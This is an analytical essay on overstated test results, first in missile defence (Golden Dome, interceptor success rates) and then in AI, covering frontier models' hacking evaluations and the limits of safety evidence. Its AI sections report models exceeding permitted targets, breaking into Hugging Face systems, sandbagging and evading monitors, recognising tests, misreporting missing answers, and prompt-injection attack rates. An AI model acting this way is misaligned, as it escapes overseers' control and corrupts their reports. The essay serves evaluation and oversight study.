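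Defenders of easier tests can reply that engineers learn little from repeated failures if every flight ends before the difficult part begins. If the booster fails, for example, they can't find out whether the kill vehicle can recognise decoys. The best test is therefore hard enough to reveal the most important weakness, but not so ambitious that other things are likely to fail first. A developer that is harmed badly by each public failure will tend to choose an easier one.

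### Choosing which failures to count

Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who directed the US Missile Defense Agency in the early 2000s, told Congress that interceptors succeeded 88% of the time when they reached the "endgame", the final approach to the target. He said that many of the failures earlier in flight came from poor quality control, so they cast no doubt on whether the technology could work.

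The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, disputed both the number and its use. It found that Kadish had undercounted endgame failures and had combined systems that intercept missiles in space with others that intercept them near the ground, even though the two kinds work quite differently. For the systems that intercept in space, the group calculated an overall success rate of 41%, and found that interceptors were slightly less likely to succeed in the endgame than to reach it. The two rates multiply to give 41%, so the endgame rate must have been below 64%, the square root of 0.41.

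An endgame rate, which leaves out tests that failed before the kill vehicle could attempt an intercept, helps engineers see which part to repair. But it overstates how well the system would protect a city, because an interceptor whose booster fails gives no protection, however good its kill vehicle is. There is also no reason to expect quality control to be better in a war.

Critics also have some freedom in what they count. Cirincione found six hits in 20 American attempts to destroy a target by collision between 1982 and the start of 1998, a success rate of 30%. At high altitude, two of 14 attempts succeeded, or 14%. The high-altitude rate is more relevant to a system that works in space, but it combines several designs from different decades.

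The ground-based system made 20 intercept attempts from 1999 to 2023.

| Dates of attempts | Hits | Attempts | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to December 2002 | 5 | 8 | prototype interceptors |
| December 2004 to February 2005 | 0 | 2 | interceptors never left their silos |
| September 2006 to December 2008 | 3 | 3 | |
| January 2010 to July 2013 | 0 | 3 | |
| June 2014 to December 2023 | 4 | 4 | one test used two interceptors |
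| **Total** | **12** | **20** | **60%** |

In May 2007 a target failed and the interceptor did not launch. Counting that test as a failure would lower the success rate to 57%. A supporter could truthfully say that the system has hit its target in every attempt since 2014, and an opponent could say that it missed in five of eight attempts between December 2004 and July 2013. Both claims are selective, though recent tests deserve more weight if engineers have fixed the faults that caused earlier failures.

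Twenty attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A system with a constant success rate from about 36% to 81% could plausibly produce 12 hits in 20. Even a system that worked 60% of the time would have a 13% chance of hitting four times in a row. These calculations assume that a real attack would resemble the tests, but the Missile Defense Agency has acknowledged that its tests contain "limitations" and "artificialities".

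### The arithmetic behind 97%

When President Trump claimed a 97% success rate in 2017, the ground-based system had hit its target in ten of 18 attempts, or 56%. The higher figure makes more sense if it refers to several interceptors fired at one target. If four are fired, each with a 56% chance of hitting, and their failures are independent, all four would miss about 4% of the time (0.44⁴), so at least one should hit about 96% of the time.

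The weakness is the word "independent". Interceptors of the same design share parts, software and assumptions about the target. Suppose that in 30% of attacks something defeats all of them, such as a decoy that every kill vehicle mistakes for the warhead. In the other 70%, each interceptor works 80% of the time. A single interceptor still succeeds in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of attacks. But four succeed in only

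0.7 × (1 − 0.2⁴) = 70%.

Firing more interceptors will never raise the figure above 70%, because extra missiles do not help when all of them have the same flaw.

Tests with one interceptor at a time cannot distinguish these two cases, because both would produce a success rate of 56%. Engineers have to find out why each miss happened and whether the other interceptors have the same problem. Patriot crews usually fired two missiles with the same fuse at each Scud to improve their chances, but an Israeli defence analyst, Reuven Pedatzur, told the House committee that Israeli experts had found the fuse ineffective at the high speeds at which Patriots met Scuds. Engineers traced the ground-based system's miss in December 2010 to vibration in the kill vehicle's guidance unit, which could also affect the other interceptors that had kill vehicles of the same design.

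A president might think that attacking a small nuclear state is acceptable if the chance of losing a city to its one surviving missile is below 10%. The risk is about 4% if failures are independent, so the president may attack, but it is 30% with the shared flaw, which would rule the attack out. The president could make the wrong choice even if every published test result was accurate.

The difference is greater still if five missiles survive and the United States fires four interceptors at each. If the interceptors fail independently, there is a 17% chance that at least one missile will get through, but almost no chance that all five will. If one shared flaw can defeat every interceptor in the attack, there is a 30% chance that all five will get through, so a leader who has planned for the loss of one city could lose five.

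### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is the Trump administration's plan to protect the United States and its allies with sensors and weapons on land, at sea and in space. On 23 June 2026, the Pentagon declared a Golden Dome test a "full mission success". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called it a "first milestone test" in a statement quoted by The Debrief. He said it had used directed energy and an automated defence system had worked "flawlessly". Directed-energy weapons damage targets with lasers or microwaves instead of interceptors. Laser Wars' *Pentagon Demonstrates Laser Weapons for Hegseth* reported that Hegseth had watched several such weapons at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico.

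A missile-defence test can succeed without intercepting a long-range missile. Janes reported one test in which a new missile-tracking radar sent data to the ground-based system for a simulated engagement. The agency said the equipment had met its mission requirements. A test like this can show that a radar and a control system work together, but it should not count as a hit in the interceptors' record.

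The Golden Dome tests seem to have had a similar purpose. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, announced in August that it had completed two. He gave few details beyond saying that one took place at White Sands in June, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). His deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said the tests were meant to check software and the links between sensors and weapons over greater distances than before. These links are essential because the system is supposed to combine equipment from several armed services. But White Sands is too small for an intercontinental missile's flight, so the test there could not have reproduced such an attack from launch to interception.

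Aerospace America (2026) quotes Guetlein's broader conclusion that both tests showed the sensors, control network and weapons "are going to be effective against the threats as they are currently designed". A test of software and communications could support that claim only if it also included realistic targets, and the programme has not published enough detail for outsiders to check. Guetlein also said that the White Sands test was only "a fraction" of what the programme had to do to deliver what the government wanted in 2028, a limitation that the phrase "full mission success" does not convey.

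Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, argued in October that the United States had no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese missile attack in the foreseeable future. They also doubted that Golden Dome could meet its more limited first aims, which include defending against a country such as North Korea. North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 long-range missiles with several warheads each and sophisticated countermeasures. A single missile launched by accident from Russia or China could carry five to ten warheads.

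They relied partly on a 2025 American Physical Society report by a study group that Lamb had chaired. The group found that no American system had shown it could intercept even one missile or warhead under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack. Even with planned improvements, the group did not expect the ground-based system to defend reliably against more than a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures during the next 15 years. The limited number of interceptors would be a problem in itself. The United States had 44 in place by the end of 2017. If it fired four at each object that might be a warhead, it would run out after 11 objects, including any decoys it failed to recognise.

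Before the critique appeared, the programme argued publicly that its first tests were only a beginning. Gibson said in August that the next year's tests would be "bigger and more complex", and that the programme wanted "to learn where failure is". This is a reasonable way to develop a new system, and it is in line with the Welch Panel's advice. But it does not answer Lamb and Grego's objection, because tests of software and communications cannot show whether the weapons would find real warheads among good decoys or stop many missiles at once.

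Gibson's wish to learn from failure also conflicts with the programme's need for money. When he spoke, most of the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request for Golden Dome depended on a spending bill that Congress had not passed, and without the money there would be no more tests. The programme had also invited companies to watch the first two tests, including some that hoped to sell it equipment. The engineers could have learned a great deal from a failure in front of these companies, but it would have given Congress a reason to hesitate over the funding.

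## Do AI companies overstate how powerful and dangerous their models are?

When an AI developer says a model is too dangerous to release, it is also telling people that the model is powerful. Such a warning can come close to a sales pitch, because the abilities that make a model dangerous often make it useful too. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal break into a bank, or help the bank repair its systems first.

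On 7 April 2026, Anthropic warned that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic did not plan to offer the model to the general public. On the same day, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced limited access for its own customers in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), which described "a fundamentally new model class".

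### Who responds to a warning, and how

Investors who believe a warning like Anthropic's may pay more for the company's shares, since a model that matches expert security researchers ought to earn a lot. Customers may choose the company over its rivals. Some recruits will join because the work looks important, or because they want to make AI safer. Regulators may ask the company's experts to help write the rules, but they may also stop the company from selling the model.

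These reactions can conflict. A danger that impresses investors may also make them worry about bans and lawsuits. Filters that reassure a regulator will annoy customers when they block harmless requests. An employee who fully believes the warning may leave. The company benefits most if everyone thinks the model is safe in its hands but would be dangerous in anyone else's.

An outsider who knows about these motives should give a warning less weight, but not ignore it. Suppose that 20% of new models are dangerous enough to justify a warning, and that developers warn about 90% of those. If they also warn about 10% of the harmless ones by mistake, an outsider who hears a warning should raise their estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 69%. If the prospect of good publicity leads developers to warn about 60% of the harmless ones, the estimate should rise only to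 about 27%. The developers may believe every warning they give, since people easily persuade themselves of things that are good for business.

### The critics and Scott Alexander's reply

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) calls such warnings "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology. Jones says the warnings may lead the public to suspect companies of hiding everyday harms such as copyright theft, bias and environmental damage, and of asking for regulation to raise their rivals' costs. Jones accepts that a rogue AI making biological weapons or attacking vital infrastructure is a serious risk, but argues that constant predictions of extinction, usually in round numbers and with little evidence, make it harder for the public to recognise a serious warning.

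A week later, the American blogger Alexander (2026) replied to such critics, though not to Jones by name, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Alexander considers all their explanations "clearly false" and offers three arguments.

Independent researchers are worried too. A 2024 survey led by Katja Grace covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both began campaigning about the danger in 2023. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he is not worried. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise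 the company.

This is strong evidence that companies did not invent the fear, but it does little to support their claims about particular products. A professor can see a 10% chance of disaster from future AI without thinking a current model is too dangerous to sell. The survey also collected opinions, and researchers worried about AI may have been more likely to answer it.

Alexander also argues that company leaders held these views before they had companies. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, debated the risks of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said publicly that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety.

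So Amodei did not adopt the belief to sell Claude. But his company chooses when to publish a warning, how to word it and how much publicity to give it. One of Alexander's own examples shows that a company can have both commercial aims and sincere concern, and its public statements may reflect both. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money?"

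Alexander's last argument is that such a plot would be foolish, and events in June 2026 support it. Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on them three days later, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. The government would have had less reason to act if nobody had thought the underlying model was dangerous.

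The episode shows that talking about danger is a risky way to sell a product. Companies may still try it, because they often take commercial risks that turn out badly.

The critics' other charges need separate evidence. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. This is true only if the talk takes attention or money away from those harms, and Jones says only that people might suspect it does. The charge also fits Mythos poorly, because the warnings about Mythos concern breaking into computer systems, which criminals already do.

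The charge about regulation is more plausible, because compliance often costs large and small companies similar amounts. A rule that costs every developer $10 million a year would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion, but 20% if it earns $50 million. After the June episode, Anthropic called for "strong regulation" and began drafting an industry standard for judging how serious a failure of safeguards is. It named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners and invited other developers to join. However, Anthropic wanted the regulation to apply to frontier developers, the companies with the most advanced models, and a rule limited to them would spare most small firms. Critics can therefore learn more from a rule's details than from guessing why a company supports it.

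### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI made an early and much-discussed decision to withhold the largest version of GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text. It published a small version but said people might use the largest to produce fake news, spam or messages in somebody else's name. It released bigger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already published a copy they had trained themselves.

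The absence of misuse during those nine months proves little, since OpenAI withheld the full model for most of them. The years afterwards are better evidence, because anyone could download GPT-2 and no known disaster came from it, though much better text generators soon followed. OpenAI had described the delay as a precaution and an experiment in responsible publication, which was more modest than many of the headlines. Still, its fears about GPT-2 itself were exaggerated.

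### What Anthropic said about Mythos and what it sold

Anthropic's claims in 2026 were more specific, so outsiders could check more of them. It said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw.

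The developers had already fixed the flaws that Anthropic described. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from a document. The hash does not reveal the document, but outsiders will later be able to use it to confirm that Anthropic has not changed the document.

Eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, received access, as did more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and planned to charge participants after that. It also published a 244-page system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was its first system card for a model that was not on sale. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that limiting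 access "sounds necessary to me".

Two months later Anthropic began selling Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, pointed out that the release came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares on the stock market. A cynic could conclude that Anthropic played down the danger because it needed revenue. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic executive, told Nolan that the company released the model then because it had become more confident in the safeguards. Fable 5 passes most requests about dangerous biology or hacking to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of defenders.

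Anthropic's statements do not contradict each other. In April it had already said that it eventually wanted people to use Mythos-class models widely, once safeguards could block their most dangerous outputs. But anyone who read in April that defending the world's computer systems "might take years" could fairly have expected to wait longer than two months.

Anthropic also chose the facts that helped it with each audience. In April it had reason to stress how far ahead Mythos Preview was. In June it wanted the government to lift the export controls, so it stressed how ordinary the results of the Amazon researchers' method were. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and even the much smaller Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Both accounts can be true, because the method may have reached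 only routine abilities and left the most dangerous ones blocked.

### What outsiders measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also had the model try to break into a simulated computer network, or "cyber range", called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps. It averaged 22 steps across its attempts, compared with 16 for Anthropic's previous best model.

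By the end of April, the claim that Mythos was exceptional looked weaker. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported new AISI scores on the expert puzzles of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. Willison (2026) observed that anybody could use GPT-5.5.

One reason is that AISI had first tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results for a newer version, which was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower.

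| When AISI reported | Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
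| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts per model are too few to tell similar models apart. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos were equally good at The Last Ones and succeeded nine times between them, Mythos would get six or more of those successes by chance about 18% of the time.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about 15 sets of tests. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend (with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (one to five). Many of the tests that had made the two models look equal were too easy to show a difference, because both scored close to the maximum.

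These tests mostly measured how well a model can exploit a known flaw, and it is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

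The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had already tried several AI tools before Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Curl was a hard test, because those tools had left little to find. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers.

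### A harder network

AISI's spring ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected company. AISI started building harder ranges.

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

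GPT-6 Astra's scores varied greatly with the test. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. Someone who saw only the perfect score would think the model far more reliable than it was.

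AISI's December test came close to the second part of OpenAI's definition. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research department's computers. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

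Several conditions favoured the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them from AISI's technical report:

- AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards.
- Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI system responded to the attack.
- One important Windows protection was off because it did not work properly in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
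- The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on.
- A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

A response team could make a large difference. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours. If defenders had a 10% chance each hour of noticing and stopping the attack, an attack of that length would escape them about 20% of the time. But the median run cost $168, so an attacker could make ten independent attempts for roughly $1,700 and would succeed at least once about 89% of the time. In practice, after early failures the defenders might be more alert, or the attacker might learn to be quieter.

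Other conditions could make the test *understate* the danger. AISI noted that a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve the model's results.

Success on Zero Energy is good evidence that both models can attack a new target when they know only the general goal, although an unmonitored network is less protected than the word "hardened" suggests. The test did not cover the first part of OpenAI's definition, which is finding and exploiting new flaws in many real critical systems.

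AISI published the favourable conditions, but some readers will know the result only from the news. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, correctly reported the 12 successes and the missing safeguards, but the five hours in the headline was a third of the median time.

### High scores and ordinary work

Companies also promote their models as workers. Penn told Nolan, "We recommend that customers give their most challenging work to Fable 5," and said the model could replace people in some uses.

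Epoch AI tested later models on tasks from its staff's own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra nearly tie on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Either company could truthfully advertise its place on the index, but a customer would be wrong to assume that the two models would do Epoch AI's work equally well.

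*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had described the method a month earlier. Graders check each piece of work against a list of what they would expect from a human employee, and 100% means Epoch AI could hand over the task to the model. A score of 65% is therefore a failure, because somebody still has to find and correct the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about those models.

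Benchmarks can miss such problems because they favour tasks that a computer can grade, and because developers sometimes train models to do well on them. But a near-tie on the index can also be accurate, as it was for the previous versions. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, and both averaged 65% on the work tasks in October.

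The 17-point gap may not apply to other employers. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as finance, law and chip design. Some work is also ready to hand over to models. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

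### Which claims held up

| Claim | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The full GPT-2 was too risky to release in early 2019 | overstated | no known disaster followed its release |
| Mythos Preview was a leap in exploiting flaws | held up | Epoch AI put it about seven months ahead of the trend |
| Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws | cannot yet be judged | the amount of searching rose at the same time |
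| Other developers would soon match Mythos Preview's abilities | largely held up | GPT-5.5 came close within weeks, and the Astra models later beat a harder range |
| Astra might have Critical hacking ability | held up | both Astra models beat Zero Energy, though without active defenders |
| Customers should give Fable their hardest work | overstated for research like Epoch AI's | even Fable 5.2 fell short of the employee standard |
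| AI could cause human extinction | cannot yet be judged | no test of present models can settle it |

Anthropic's warning that the spread of these abilities could have severe consequences is also hard to judge. Sceptics point out that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. That counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but Anthropic had said only that the damage *could* be severe. Defenders had also spent weeks that spring repairing flaws that Mythos Preview had found, so the lack of a catastrophe might mean that the danger was small or that the precautions worked. To tell which, investigators would need to know how many of the repaired flaws criminals could have found and used with the models already on sale.

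## How evidence that an AI model is safe can overstate safety

Developers that warn about a model's dangers usually also want to sell it, so they have to persuade people that it is safe enough to use. They publish much of their evidence in system cards. This evidence can support four separate claims, and strong evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

| Claim | Usual evidence | How it can mislead |
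|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do a certain dangerous thing | low scores on tests of that ability | the testers may not have tried hard enough to draw the ability out |
| Its safeguards will hold | the share of test attacks that fail | the developer chose the attacks, and real attackers can keep trying |
| It behaves as intended | few bad actions in simulated work | the model may recognise the test, and an average can hide rare failures |
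| The company will keep to its safety framework | published rules, and reports on how the company applied them | the company can rewrite the rules |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability as Critical, the highest level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI therefore could not argue that Astra was incapable of serious attacks, and its case for release depended on the other three claims.

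### Low scores on dangerous tasks

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers gave it too few attempts, poor tools or an unhelpful prompt. A model that succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. A tester who stops there may conclude that the model can't do the task, even though a criminal who tries 100 times will almost certainly succeed at least once.

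Refusals cause a similar problem. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions about dangerous biology correctly, answers 30 wrongly and refuses the rest, it may know anything from 40% to 70% of the answers. OpenAI counts refusals as successes on such tests to get a cautious upper estimate. But that correction fails if a model gives wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection. This shows that Astra could hide an ability under pressure, but doesn't show that it would do so otherwise.

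The wording of a question also matters. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares how 21 models answered questions in their original wording and in other versions. The table gives the median model's results.

| Test | Right in the original wording | Right in every wording | Right in at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths problems) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% |
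| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% |

The last column is the relevant one for claims that a model cannot do something, because a criminal needs only one wording that works. On GSM8K, the median model correctly answered at least one other version of 64% of the questions it had originally failed. For deciding whether to rely on a model, the "every wording" column is more relevant. These tests do not cover dangerous subjects, where the gaps may be larger or smaller.

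### Safeguards and patient attackers

A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in something a model reads, such as a web page. In OpenAI's tests, the share of these attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have had about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once at the old rate and a 19% chance at the new one. Despite this large improvement, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would still have an 88% chance. Real attempts are not independent, since some attacks never work however often they are repeated, while others may work every time.

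The choice of attacks can also make a new model look safer than it is. OpenAI compared Astra with earlier GPT models on a fixed set of prompts that its attacking programs had written to defeat those earlier models. It acknowledged that the earlier models would therefore score worse, so the comparison exaggerates Astra's advantage. To make the test fairer, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking program that it had not used in training. It also ran a harder test in which attackers could adapt to the model's replies, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt.

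In one respect these tests understate the protection, because OpenAI ran them without the extra filters that it uses in its products.

### Good behaviour in simulated work

At launch, OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model", meaning the one that best follows the intentions of its users and developer. In one test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra in none.

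OpenAI based the test on an incident that summer, when its models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Sol and an unreleased model were involved, but not Astra. Testing for a known failure is a sensible way to check whether it has been fixed, but it gives weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

How much a score of 0% shows also depends on the number of trials. If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce 10,000 failures. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability. Anyone who read only the launch announcement would have missed it.

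Many safety claims only compare a model with an earlier one. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if customers gave Astra three times as much unsupervised work as Sol, it would misbehave about 1.5 times as many times in total. Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem in its risk report on Mythos Preview. It described the model as apparently its "best-aligned" release to date, but also as better at getting round restrictions and more likely to work without supervision.

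### What an average leaves out

An average score can hide failures that appear only when a question is worded differently. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, the median model failed at least one other version of 18% of the GSM8K problems it had solved in their original wording. The share was 82% for the least consistent model.

A correct answer shows only that the model can handle the question as worded. A developer that tests only one wording of each question and fixes whatever goes wrong will miss many faults.

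GSM8K measures ability, so these figures are weak evidence of how often models behave dangerously. But small failure rates also matter for safety, because the risk accumulates over many steps. An AI agent that acts safely in 99.9% of its steps has about an 18% chance of taking at least one unsafe action in a 200-step task.

### Tests that the model recognises

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra when it reasoned at length. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra showed more such signs than its predecessor.

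The effect on a safety score depends on how many tests the model recognises and how much its behaviour changes. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 41% of tests, testers will measure about 3%, which is too low but still a useful warning. If it recognises 90%, they will measure 0.5%.

Nobody knows how closely real models fit this example. A model may mention that it is in a test and behave no differently, or recognise a test without mentioning it. It may even behave worse in a test because nothing seems to be at stake. Anthropic recreated a hacking exercise in which Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time. They did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result doesn't show whether they would have acted the same way against a real company.

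### Safety scores that rise with ability

A model's safety score can also rise just because the model becomes more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined many models' results on ordinary benchmarks into a single measure of general ability, then compared that measure with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, get a higher score on one of these benchmarks, and announce progress on safety without having done any safety work.

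The higher score may still reflect a real benefit, since a model that knows more medicine will give fewer wrong doses. But it does not show that the model is less willing to do harm, and the same knowledge may help someone who wants to poison people.

Some newer tests are harder to pass through ability alone. An impossible task, for instance, has no legitimate solution, and a more capable model may be better at finding a forbidden one. Other measures of safety have worsened in more capable models. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitors when told to carry out sabotage. A company that published only its alignment scores would have reported an improvement without disclosing that it had become less able to check those scores.

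### Rules that the company can rewrite

Testing a model cannot establish that a company will keep to its safety framework, because that claim is about people. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and noted that most risk management was still voluntary.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees their decisions. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company also says it will continue to "use and evolve" its own rules. OpenAI has good reason to revise them as it learns more, but it could also relax a rule shortly before a model would break it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers legal duties that OpenAI cannot change by itself, such as those under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

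A company's conduct is better evidence than its rules. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. On 28 August it restarted a large run under new safety and security requirements. The delay presumably cost money, though outsiders could not see which computers were idle or what the company would otherwise have done with them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public, so each had a reason to present its choice as the responsible one.

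### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the travel agency bears the cost. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms can then add their own safety training and compete for customers.

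If the provider's training is at level *n* and a firm adds *k*, the firm's total safety level is

*k* + *n*^ρ,

where ρ is below 1 because general training is less useful for the firm's particular task. Each firm adds training until another unit would cost more than the accidents it prevents. Firms will pay more for a safer model because it saves them work, but the provider receives only part of that saving.

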